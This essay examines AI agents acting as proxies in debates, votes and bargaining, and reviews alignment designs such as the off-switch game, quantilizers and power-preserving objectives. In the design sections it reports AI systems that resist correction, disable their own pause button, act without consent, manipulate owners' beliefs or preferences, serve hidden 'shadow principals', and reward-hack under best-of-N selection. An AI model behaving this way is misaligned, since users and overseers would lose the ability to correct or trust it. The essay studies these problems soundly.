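*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where AI agents debate on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written record of her views. On a schedule she sets, it joins debates on subjects the record seems to cover, without asking her first. The agents write opinions, propose joint statements and rank all the proposals, and a voting rule picks the winner. By the time of the paper, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140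 debates.

The opinions were rather alike. On a scale where identical texts score 1, opinions that agents wrote unprompted had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same debate. In one debate, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same four words. Longer memory files didn't reduce the similarity. It probably doesn't come from one company's model, because agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747. Opinions written after an interview on the topic scored lower, at 0.649, but the comparison is rough because there were only 33 of them and the people who sat through an interview may have had more distinctive views. The scale also measures texts rather than positions, so two opinions could use similar language and still disagree.

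Owners could correct their agents, but of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only 8 ever revised one, although the site sent a weekly email about something the agent had done that might misrepresent its owner. Some of the others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, think people don't bother to check when a debate won't change anything. Corrections also mainly affect future opinions. If an owner edits her agent's memory after it has joined 40 debates, its old opinions stay the same until she finds and changes each one.

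The winning statements tended to be vague. On a scale of 1 to 5 for how ready the statements were to put into practice, two AI judges gave them averages of 2.2 and 1.5. Statements from a single AI that read all the opinions and was told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can be representative or practical but not fully both, since naming a deadline or a responsible body loses some supporters. Their evidence for this trade-off is mixed. The specific statements represented the agents better than a plainly worded alternative in 26% of one judge's clear verdicts and 87% of the other's.

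In the budget study by Anthis and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, participants also tried a third arrangement, with no debate at all. They rated each of the three from 1 to 10:

| How the person took part | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Debated with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Had an agent interview her and debate for her | 6.9 |
| Had a single AI interview her and write the budget | 6.1 |

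On this scale, representation closed about half the gap between the single AI and taking part directly. The paper's more favorable figure of 68% matches the results of a longer satisfaction questionnaire. The "direct" discussion also involved no other humans. When the researchers asked participants to compare an agent with a discussion among people, they were evenly split.

The team had begun with a more open-ended task, in which agents for invented people wrote rules for groups of AI agents. All 1,000 debates ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. The invented people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies, but also in 69% of policies from groups that hadn't included them. The researchers switched to budgets, which force some disagreement because giving more to one priority means giving less to another.

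Neither study measured whether anyone's long-term interests were served. A participant could be delighted with both her agent and the budget, and still regret the budget ten years later.

Low and colleagues also describe a stricter standard, from Jarrett and colleagues (2025). A digital representative is faithful if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with the person herself. Jarrett's team showed that language models with extra training can come close to meeting this standard when a group is seeking consensus. The standard works well for a committee of five, but in a large electorate one vote almost never changes the result. If researchers replaced one citizen at a time, a proxy that voted at random would nearly always pass, but replacing everyone at once with such proxies could change the result completely.

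### When proxies make the same mistake

Suppose 1,001 citizens vote on whether a flood barrier will save more than it costs, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, about 601 will be right on average, with a standard deviation of about 15. A correct majority needs only 501, so the chance of a wrong result is less than one in a billion. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem.

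Now suppose all 1,001 proxies copy the answer of one language model, which is also right 60% of the time. The majority is then right only 60% of the time. Each proxy is as accurate as its owner, so testing proxies individually would not reveal the problem. Even if the model were right 80% of the time, and so more accurate than every citizen, the electorate would make worse decisions than it would without proxies.

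The damage doesn't require everyone to copy. Suppose 300 proxies follow the 60% model and the other 701 citizens judge for themselves. When the model is wrong, only about 421 votes are right, and the majority almost certainly fails. In general, if a fraction c of voters copy the model, the share of correct votes when it is wrong is:

0.6 × (1 − c)

This falls below one half once c is above one sixth. In a large electorate, a fairly small minority of proxies that share an error can therefore defeat a well-informed, independent majority.

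Human voters aren't independent either, since they read the same newspapers and follow the same parties, but the limited evidence suggests that language models are more alike than people are. The invented Koreans, for example, gave identical answers far more often than real ones. Debate may not correct this. Jang and colleagues had groups of six agents debate for three rounds. Some groups began unanimously on one side, some unanimously on the other, and some evenly divided. On six of seven questions, the groups ended up with similar views wherever they had started, sometimes with a majority for a position that no agent had held at first. On five questions, the views of real Koreans lay outside the range of these results. Citizens could therefore give their proxies very different instructions for such a debate and still get much the same law.

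### Loyal proxies and shared costs

Proxies can also harm their owners without making any mistakes. Suppose 100 households live in a valley where smoke collects in winter. A wood stove is worth 3 units of welfare to the household that lights it, and its smoke costs every household 0.1, including that one. Greta's proxy runs her heating and cares only about her. Lighting the stove gains her 3 − 0.1 = 2.9, whatever the neighbours do, so the proxy lights it. The other 99 proxies reason the same way, and each household ends up with:

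3 − (100 × 0.1) = −7

Everyone would have been better off at 0, with no stoves lit. More accurate or more loyal proxies wouldn't help, because each one already makes the best choice available for its owner.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment that help describe this failure. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment if it pursues the goals of society, counting everyone it affects. The difference lies in externalities, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them or been compensated. In one example, Mark builds a system to maximize engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarization. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because the system damaged something he cared about. If he doesn't mind, only social alignment has failed. Greta's proxy has direct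 alignment but not social alignment.

A loyal proxy would take the neighbours into account if Greta did. Her stove makes the other 99 households worse off by 9.9 units in total, so if she weights their welfare at w times her own, the stove is worth 2.9 − 9.9w to her. Her proxy would leave it unlit if w were above about 0.29. Plenty of people care this much about their neighbours, but a proxy that learned about Greta from her shopping and her complaints about the cold might not find out whether she does, and a developer who wanted satisfied customers might not ask it to.

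If the proxies instead voted on a rule for the whole valley, all 100 would support a ban on stoves, since each household would go from −7 to 0. But voting doesn't solve every such problem. Suppose a subsidy gives 3 units to each of 51 households and taxes all 100 households 2 units each. The 51 gain 1 each and the other 49 lose 2 each, so the valley as a whole loses 47 units, but loyal proxies would still pass the subsidy 51 to 49.

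Korinek and Balwit accept that society has no complete ranking of outcomes, but they would require AI systems to respect the rankings on which nearly everyone agrees. This would rule out the smoky valley, where the agreement is unanimous, but leave the subsidy to politics. They also think that social alignment will usually need outside intervention, such as laws, social norms or changes to markets, because an operator has no reason of her own to account for harm to others.

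### What people tell their own proxies

So far, the proxies have known what their owners want. But an owner may have reasons to keep things from her proxy, or to mislead it. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people who each decide how much to reveal. If a person reveals a fraction α of her views, then in the simplest version of the model her proxy expresses:

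α × (what she wants) + (1 − α) × (the AI's default guess)

The group's decision is the average of what the two proxies express. Each person wants to keep her total loss low:

loss = (what she wants − the decision)² + cost of explaining herself

Suppose Greta and her neighbour Emil are setting the valley's quiet hours. The AI assumes by default that people want no change, but each of them wants three extra hours of quiet. With the cost formula from Chen and colleagues' simulations, −ln(1 − α), each relies partly on the other to do the explaining and reveals two thirds of their views. The decision is therefore two extra hours instead of three.

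If Emil wants three fewer hours instead, each reveals eight ninths, because each wants to keep the other's proxy from dominating. The decision is no change, the same as if both had stated their views in full. In this model, proxies therefore represent like-minded people less well than they represent opponents, and the decision like-minded people reach shifts towards the AI's default.

Nobody has tested this on real owners. The finding that nobody reveals everything also follows directly from an assumption that complete disclosure is infinitely burdensome. However, people should have more reason to rely on others in a large group, because each person's interview affects the outcome less. This may be one reason so few people on Habermolt corrected their agents.

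People can gain by lying to their proxies as well as by holding back, which is the case Chen and colleagues consider. Suppose three households decide how many thousand pounds to spend on street lights by averaging their proxies' figures. Two want 20 and Greta wants 50, so honest proxies would settle on 30. If Greta tells her proxy that she wants 110, the average is exactly 50. Once the other households realise this, they have a reason to claim that they want nothing. Low and Duys acknowledge that people could game Habermolt similarly, by pushing their agents towards extreme positions or sending several agents. A lie could also mislead Greta's own proxy later. Habermolt's agents use the same memory in every debate, so an exaggeration about street lights could affect what her agent says about schools.

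Some evidence about exaggeration is reassuring. In nearly 6,000 simulated debates, Anthis and colleagues varied the instructions that invented people gave their agents. They measured influence by how much of the group's final budget matched what the person had wanted. Agents that stated their person's preferences in numbers had more influence than agents that gave none, but exaggerated numbers helped less than honest ones. In these debates another AI drafted the budget after hearing the arguments, so an extreme figure didn't automatically move the result, as it would have if the figures had simply been averaged.

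Agents did gain influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. In a second set of debates, with five of Google's Gemini models, going from about 5 words per message to 100 was worth about 3.4 percentage points of the budget, and going from the most cooperative setting to the least was worth about 3.1. If the two effects add up, they come to 6.5 points, slightly more than the average 6.2 points from having an agent in the debate at all. Agents that spoke last in each round also did almost 2 points better than those that spoke first.

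As with the stoves, each person gains by asking for a wordy, stubborn agent, but if everybody does it, the advantage largely cancels and the debate gets worse. Owners may well ask for such agents. In the study with real people, participants with less cooperative agents were more in favour of being represented instead of speaking for themselves. Four fifths of participants were at least moderately worried that people would manipulate the system. *AI Mediators* (2026) treats the design of agents as a strategic game of this kind and argues that the game needs mediation to promote social welfare.

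### Could the proxies make a deal?

The best reply to the smoky valley example is that the proxies could bargain. People can settle such conflicts privately if bargaining is easy enough, an idea that goes back to Ronald Coase. Greta's stove is worth 2.9 to her and does her neighbours 9.9 of harm in total. If they paid her any amount between those figures not to light it, everyone could be better off. In practice, 99 households rarely organize such a payment, because the meetings would be a greater burden on them than the smoke.

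Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, expects AI agents to remove most of these costs. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, he imagines a family whose child has asthma. Their agent sets a high price for diesel lorries to enter their street, and a delivery company's agent decides whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop the price at once. This pricing is more flexible than a ban, which treats an emergency and a pointless trip alike. Agents could also almost instantly form a coalition of 10,000 residents against a polluting factory, when today those residents might never find one another. *The Coasean Singularity?* also predicts that agents will dramatically reduce the costs of doing business. Obadia (2026) describes a similar hope that agents will negotiate cheaply and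 represent people faithfully.

People still have an incentive to mislead when bargaining is easy. Each of Greta's neighbours would like the others to pay her, so each has a reason to let their agent claim that the smoke doesn't bother them. When a deal needs everyone's consent, someone can also hold out for an absurd price. Krier suggests that homeowners negotiating with a developer should each privately enter the lowest price they would accept. Software would combine these into one offer with the same price for everyone, so that nobody could gain by overstating their minimum.

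Whether an owner gains by overstating his minimum depends on how the software sets the price. Suppose three owners would accept £10,000, £20,000 and £30,000, and the developer would pay up to £50,000 each. If all three must agree, the common price must be at least £30,000. If the software sets it at the highest minimum, the third owner can enter £45,000 and raise everyone's payment. He risks losing the deal only if he misjudges the developer's budget. He would gain nothing by overstating his minimum if the price didn't depend on it, but then the software would need another way to set the price.

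As a further safeguard, Krier suggests taxing people on the values they claim. An owner who says her house is worth £1 million to her would pay tax on £1 million, so exaggerating would cost her money. But an honest owner who claimed the same value would pay just as much. Suppose her house would sell for £300,000, but she wouldn't leave for less than £1 million because she raised her children there. At a rate of 2%, she would pay £20,000 a year instead of £6,000.

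### Unequal wealth and unequal agents

Bargaining also favours people with money. Suppose Emil's daughter has asthma, and he would want £5 to accept a lorry passing his house but can afford only £1 to keep it away. A detour would cost the company £3. If the law gives Emil a right to clean air, the company takes the detour, because that is cheaper than paying him £5. If the law gives the company a right to use the road, the lorry goes past his house, because he can't pay £3 for the detour. Even when the agents bargain perfectly, the outcome depends on who holds the right, and somebody has to decide that before the bargaining starts.

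Krier proposes a second mode for values a community shares, in which everyone's agent has one vote regardless of wealth. This would protect Emil if his neighbours sympathized with him. But people would disagree about which matters to settle by market and which by vote, and the rich would have a reason to prefer the market. Krier also acknowledges a problem associated with the economist Daron Acemoglu, that people with political power can't credibly promise not to exploit it later.

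The proxies may be unequal. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tested language models as buyers and sellers and found that users with weaker agents face significant losses against stronger ones. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied bargaining in supply chains, where more capable models captured more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal. In Anthis and colleagues' debates, agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on four other companies' models, and agents based on Mistral Large had the least. The gap can be small, since the five Gemini models differed by only 1.3 points. But the citizens who could pay for the best agents would probably be the ones who had them, and even a small advantage in every vote and purchase would add up over a lifetime.

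An agent may also serve interests its owner can't see. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may serve alongside its user's. If Emil's agent came free from a company that also sold routing software to the delivery firm, he would have no easy way to tell whether it had bargained hard for him.

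There is also little evidence that agents can organize large markets unaided. Imas and Krishnan gave each agent one good and made it want a different one. Two agents traded easily, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half the attempts succeeded. Twelve agents form 66 possible pairs, and Krier's 10,000 residents would form about 50 million. A central planner helped a little. The agents could issue IOUs but never began using them as money, even though language models readily explain in conversation why money is useful. When the researchers added an exchange with money, every trade succeeded.

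This only partly counts against Krier, because his agents would have prices and institutions from the start, and the experiment supports him on the value of prices. But the experiment had no pollution, holdouts or unequal wealth, and the exchange worked without friction. The agents needed a well-designed market before they could cooperate, and designing one for clean air or quiet streets involves the disputes about rights that bargaining was supposed to avoid.

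### Citizens who weren't there

Even a fair agreement between proxies may mean little to the people they represent. Suppose the valley's proxies agree that households may light stoves only on the 30 coldest nights. Greta's proxy gave way after hearing about Emil's daughter. Greta heard none of this, and in October she learns that she can't light her stove. If she had been at the meeting, she might have changed her mind. Instead, she may ignore the rule or vote against whoever enforces it. Her proxy could send her a summary, but Habermolt's emails persuaded few people to return.

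Defenders of citizens' assemblies value them partly because people reconsider their views when they have to listen and give reasons. In the Korean assembly on nuclear reactors, most of the undecided members made up their minds. Low and colleagues point out that their platform moves most of this deliberation to the agents. When an owner revises an opinion, the platform has no way to distinguish a mistake by her agent from a change of mind.

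In the budget study, participants changed their own budgets almost as much when an agent spoke for them as when they spoke for themselves. But they also sat for an interview and rated their satisfaction three times during each process, which a busy citizen with a hundred debates under way would not do, so the result may not hold for people who leave everything to an agent. The study also had no group that simply answered the budget question twice, so some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency.

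Low and Duys share the worry that people will get out of practice at arguing if AI does it for them. They would use agents mainly where people now have no say because including them costs too much. If Greta could never have attended the meeting, she loses no practice by having a proxy. More is lost if the valley used to hold a meeting every autumn and stops because everyone now has a proxy.

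## Which designs avoid these failures, and what do they cost?

A system that maximizes a fixed objective usually has no reason to let anyone correct it, because a correction can only lower its score. One remedy is an assistance game, in which a person and the AI receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on the person's preferences, and the AI starts out unsure what those are, so it has a reason to ask her and to accept her answer.

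### What a question is worth

Suppose Marta's depot lets drivers move permanently to the early shift, and her proxy can submit the form. The proxy thinks there is a 60% chance that she would love the free afternoons, which would make the move worth 10 units to her. It gives a 40% chance to her hating the four o'clock alarm, which would make the move worth −20. It has three options:

- **Act:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
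- **Do nothing:** 0
- **Ask:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Asking is the best option because Marta will approve the move only if it is good for her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to press its off switch. If the human always chooses what is best for her, and the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, waiting has the highest expected value, even if the robot is nearly certain that the action is good. The robot has no reason to disable the switch, because she will press it only when the action would be bad for her.

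The advantage shrinks if Marta makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth:

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 + 0.4 × ε × (−20) = 6 − 14ε

Asking is better than doing nothing as long as she is wrong less than about 43% of the time. But a more confident proxy stops asking at a much lower error rate. If it is 95% sure that she would love the early shift, acting at once is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10.5ε, where ε is her error rate.

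| How often Marta answers wrongly | Value of asking if the proxy is 60% sure | Value of asking if the proxy is 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 8.45 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 6.35 |
| **Best alternative** | **0 (do nothing)** | **8.5 (act)** |

If the confident proxy estimates that her error rate is above about 9.5%, it submits the form without asking her. It could easily reach that estimate, since people in Park and colleagues' study changed about one answer in five within two weeks.

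Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under their formula, if Marta errs 27% of the time over a gain of 10, she errs only 12% of the time over a loss of 20. For the less confident proxy, asking her is then worth 3.4, compared with 2.2 if she erred 27% of the time in both cases. They also accept that some people should not have the final say. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

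The strongest objection is that nobody can guarantee the system will ask before acting. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant that could book an expensive hotel for Alice. It estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, booking without asking becomes the better choice. The same reasoning could lead a more powerful system to carry out, without asking, a climate plan that turned the sky permanently orange.

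Neth grants that a system with accurate beliefs about Alice is right to ignore an answer that is probably a mistake, but points out that the design was supposed to spare its makers from having to describe her preferences correctly. If the system's deference depends on its initial beliefs about her preferences, its makers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* makes the related point that a robot has less incentive to defer to someone it considers irrational. An assistant that had learned to explain Ines's scrolling as weakness of will would therefore have less reason to listen when she defended it.

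Detailed information about a person also weakens an AI's incentive to defer to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that an AI that has all the information its user has never needs to defer to her. A perfect digital twin of Marta would come close to this, so predicting her accurately would remove one reason to consult her.

Deferring to a user can lead to worse outcomes, even when she is perfectly rational, if each side knows something the other doesn't. In an example from Garber and colleagues, only the user knows which version of an operating system she has, and only the AI knows which version some file-deleting code was written for. If the AI always waits for her permission, the best average payoff is 1. If it runs the code for the older system and asks only before running the code that could crash her computer, the average is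 1.75. The AI could avoid this problem by telling her everything it knows, but they show that limited communication can make it defer less.

Making the AI as uncertain as possible doesn't solve these problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an underconfident system becomes ineffective, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Questions also take up the attention that a proxy is supposed to save. If a minor bill has a hundredth of the stakes of Marta's shift change, asking her about it is worth only 0.06 units, which may not make up for the interruption. Few owners on Habermolt corrected their agents, so a proxy can't count on corrections it doesn't request.

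### Optimizing less

Another approach addresses the Goodhart effect by limiting how hard the system pursues its objective, since the objective may be wrong. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes one such design, the quantilizer, by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer's designers first specify a range of ordinary actions, weighted for example by how likely a person would be to take them. The system ranks these actions by its objective and picks one at random from the top share, such as the top 10%.

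One of Owen's million plans is bad but scores highest because of a mistake, so a maximizer always picks it. Suppose the plans are all equally ordinary and their true benefits are spread evenly from 0 to 10. A quantilizer that picks at random from the best-scoring 100,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing the bad plan, and its choice is worth about 9.5 on average. Owen gives up about half a point, compared with the best plan, to make an otherwise certain failure very unlikely.

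Taylor proves that the expected harm from choosing from the top 10% of actions is at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour, because no action becomes more than ten times as likely. For the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times. *when to use quantilization* explains that, for any such limit, quantilizing achieves the highest expected score on the objective.

The weakness is that the limit on each action is a multiple of how often people ordinarily take it. Suppose 8% of the replies that friends give to someone in a quarrel are flattering, and users rate these replies highest. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top-rated 10% would then flatter people 80% of the time. Quantilizers therefore protect against bizarre plans, such as brain electrodes, much better than against common faults. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where designers would find a distribution of actions they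 could trust.

According to MIRI, quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. One reason is that increases in probability multiply across choices. If some harm requires six unusual choices in a row, and each becomes ten times as likely, the whole sequence becomes a million times as likely.

Experiments support stopping early but show that it is hard to know when to stop. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which software chose the best of several answers by a stand-in measure. As the number of answers grew, the true quality of the chosen answer rose and then collapsed. The researchers could find the peak only by calibrating their method against the true quality, and nobody has such a benchmark for happiness.

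Optimizing too little loses most of the benefit. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot-control models, which completed 43.8% of tasks safely without selection among possible actions. Choosing loosely among high-scoring actions raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but choosing very loosely lost most of the gain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that weaker optimization will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It is more positive about training systems to look only a short way ahead, with human approval as feedback. But most of the benefit of Marta's pension bill is more than 20 years away, so the people giving approval would have to do the long-term thinking for the system.

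### Protecting what people can do

A system could also ignore how happy people are and protect their ability to pursue goals of their own. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that doesn't try to learn what anyone currently wants. It considers a wide range of goals a person might have and estimates her chance p of achieving each one if she tried, allowing for her limited knowledge and her mistakes. Her power is then:

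power = log₂(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

If Owen can reliably bring about any one of four futures, the sum is 4 and his power is 2 bits. If each attempt has only a 50% chance of success, the sum is 4 × (½)² = 1 and his power is 0. Squaring the probabilities therefore rewards the AI for making people's options reliable as well as numerous.

The worst results of maximizing happiness or minimizing suffering score poorly on this objective. Owen could achieve very little while an electrode kept him in bliss, and Nadia could achieve nothing under sedation. A utility monster also can't count for more by feeling more, because no chance of success can exceed 100%.

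To combine people's power, the AI adds up −1/X for everyone, where X is the sum inside a person's logarithm. This leaves out a further adjustment that discourages the AI from sacrificing power at one time for power at another. Suppose Leila and Tom each have two reliable options, so the total is −½ − ½ = −1. If the AI takes away one of Leila's options, leaving her no choice, her term falls to −1. However many options Tom then gained, his term would still be below 0, so the total would be lower than before.

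Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid where a locked door stood between a person and her goal. The robot did not know her goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Their analysis of simple models also suggests that such a robot would ask for confirmation before irreversible acts and avoid overwhelming people with options. The results are encouraging, but a simulation with one person is weak evidence of how the design would work in a society.

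The most serious objection, which comes from the same analysis, is that an objective meant to protect human control could lead a system to take some of it away. A robot that considered itself very useful to people might disable its own pause button, because pausing it would reduce what they could achieve. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them cooperate. Because the measure may miss something important about power, Heitzig and Potham would have the AI pursue it only softly. They also call for independent attempts to break the design.

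The measure also counts options that nobody wants. Nadia hopes to have a child, which would close off many other futures. The robot should eventually help her, since a choice she can't carry out isn't an option, but it would have a reason to delay. If it voted on her behalf, it would favour bills that gave people more options, whether or not she supported those bills.

### Rights, roles and a parliament of theories

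Eckersley argued against giving an AI any single objective that ranks every outcome. One alternative is to rule out some actions before scoring the rest. If an AI may not perform a medical procedure without consent, it can't choose Owen's electrode, however much it would raise his mood.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose basing such limits on an AI's social role. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values may have no common scale. In their view, an AI should instead follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects agree on. The standards for a voting proxy might require it to follow its owner's instructions, tell her about facts that could change her mind, and never campaign to change her politics. An assistant for carers might have a duty not to lie to them, so it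 could not falsely tell Owen that his father sleeps well, even if the lie would make him happier for years.

This approach lets an AI be useful without a complete theory of the good life, just as a decent accountant can be. But professions took a long time to develop their standards, and no established profession has standards for casting a million people's votes. Rights are also harder to apply when an action only risks violating them. Every bus route carries some risk of killing a pedestrian, so an AI that may never take that risk can't run buses. Allowing a risk of one in a million requires someone to weigh lives against convenience when choosing that limit.

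Bostrom and Ord's moral parliament deals with disagreement between moral theories. Each theory gets seats in proportion to how plausible it seems, and imaginary delegates negotiate over what to do. Suppose delegates who favour happiness hold 60% of the seats and delegates who put suffering first hold 40%. The parliament has to decide whether to fund a festival and whether to pay for night nurses at a hospice. The happiness delegates want the festival and would rather spend the nurses' money on a park café.

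| | Getting its way on the festival | Getting its way on the nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness delegates | 10 | 1 |
| Suffering delegates, who oppose the festival | 1 | 10 |

The happiness delegates win both votes under simple majority rule. Bostrom suggests that delegates negotiate as if each side's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. Without a deal, the happiness delegates expect 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 and the others expect 0.4 × 11 = 4.4. If they agree to fund both the festival and the nurses, each side gets 10 on its own scale. The delegates can reach this deal without deciding how many units of one theory equal a unit of the other.

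The main objection to both approaches is that someone has to choose the standards or assign the seats. If designers gave the happiness delegates 95% of the seats, those delegates would expect 0.95 × 11 = 10.45 without a deal and would refuse the trade. The hospice would probably lose its nurses because the designers made a judgment about plausibility that many people reject. Even with a fair allocation, compromise means the AI will sometimes pass up the best action according to whichever theory is correct.

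### Loyalty and approval

A good objective won't help Marta much if her proxy secretly works for somebody else. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor et al., 2025) warns that agents controlled by the big online platforms would increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. It calls for "agent advocates", which users control and which protect their freedom to choose. This would require capable models that the platforms don't own, common technical standards, and rules to stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

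Lawyers and people who manage money for others already have a legal duty of loyalty. They must generally put the client's interests before their own and may not profit from a conflict of interest without the client's informed consent. Suppose a pension fund would pay the maker of Marta's proxy £300 for moving her £40,000 of savings into the fund, where fees one percentage point higher would cost her about £400 more a year. Under a duty of loyalty, the company could not let the payment influence the advice and would at least have to tell her about it. The proxy would also need her approval before moving the money.

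Proxies can fail even when all of them are loyal. The valley's loyal proxies filled the air with smoke, and a loyal proxy can still misunderstand what its owner wants. The owner's approval should catch such misunderstandings, but only if she can recognize them. Fell's study of household energy in Britain suggests that having her help to build the proxy could make her less alert, rather than better prepared.

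Most of Fell's participants trusted agents that often disagreed with them on new questions. Fell calls the process that produced this confidence an "overtrust engine" and suggests several causes. People tend to accept flattering, general descriptions as personal, as horoscope readers do, and they like things they helped make. The participants also seemed to remember the agent's successes better than its failures.

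Corrections didn't necessarily teach the agents much. They kept supporting cheaper energy tariffs for struggling households until their descriptions explicitly said that the owner preferred other kinds of help. One agent corrected in this way later opposed a new proposal involving such a tariff, but its owner was neutral. It had apparently learned her preference but not how strong it was or where it stopped applying.

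Fell recommends telling people about the limits of their agents and possibly restricting the agents to subjects on which they have proved accurate. The participants wanted an agent that would begin by advising them and act only with permission. But they also liked the idea because they didn't want the trouble of managing their energy, so many would probably approve bad recommendations without much thought.

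Fell did not measure trust before and after participation, so the study can't establish that helping to build an agent causes overtrust. A blind test would help show whether owners recognize their own proxies. Researchers could give Marta five answers to a new question, one from her proxy and four from other people's proxies, and ask which best represents her. If owners picked their own proxy's answer only about a fifth of the time, as they would by guessing, their confidence in it would have little to do with how well it represented them.

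### Failures that remain

None of these designs can determine what Samuel would want on reflection if that depends on which folder he reads first. An uncertain AI can ask him, but his answer will depend on which conversations he has already had. A parliament can include both of his possible future selves, but someone has to decide how many seats each one gets.

The designs also don't stop an AI from changing the person who is supposed to correct it. Neth notes that even an assistant that lets people switch it off may have an incentive to make their preferences easier to satisfy. A rule against manipulation would forbid the obvious cases, but someone would still have to decide whether less obvious ones were manipulation or good advice.

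Errors that many proxies share would also remain, and asking every owner for approval would not reveal them, because each owner sees only her own proxy's answers. An auditor could examine the proxies as a group, but would need reliable evidence of what the owners would have decided without their proxies.

Finally, correction may come too late to be useful. Marta would know within a week that she wanted to move back to the late shift, and she could do so if her depot allowed it. But she will not find out how the pension bill affected her until she is 67, which is 22 years after her proxy voted on it.
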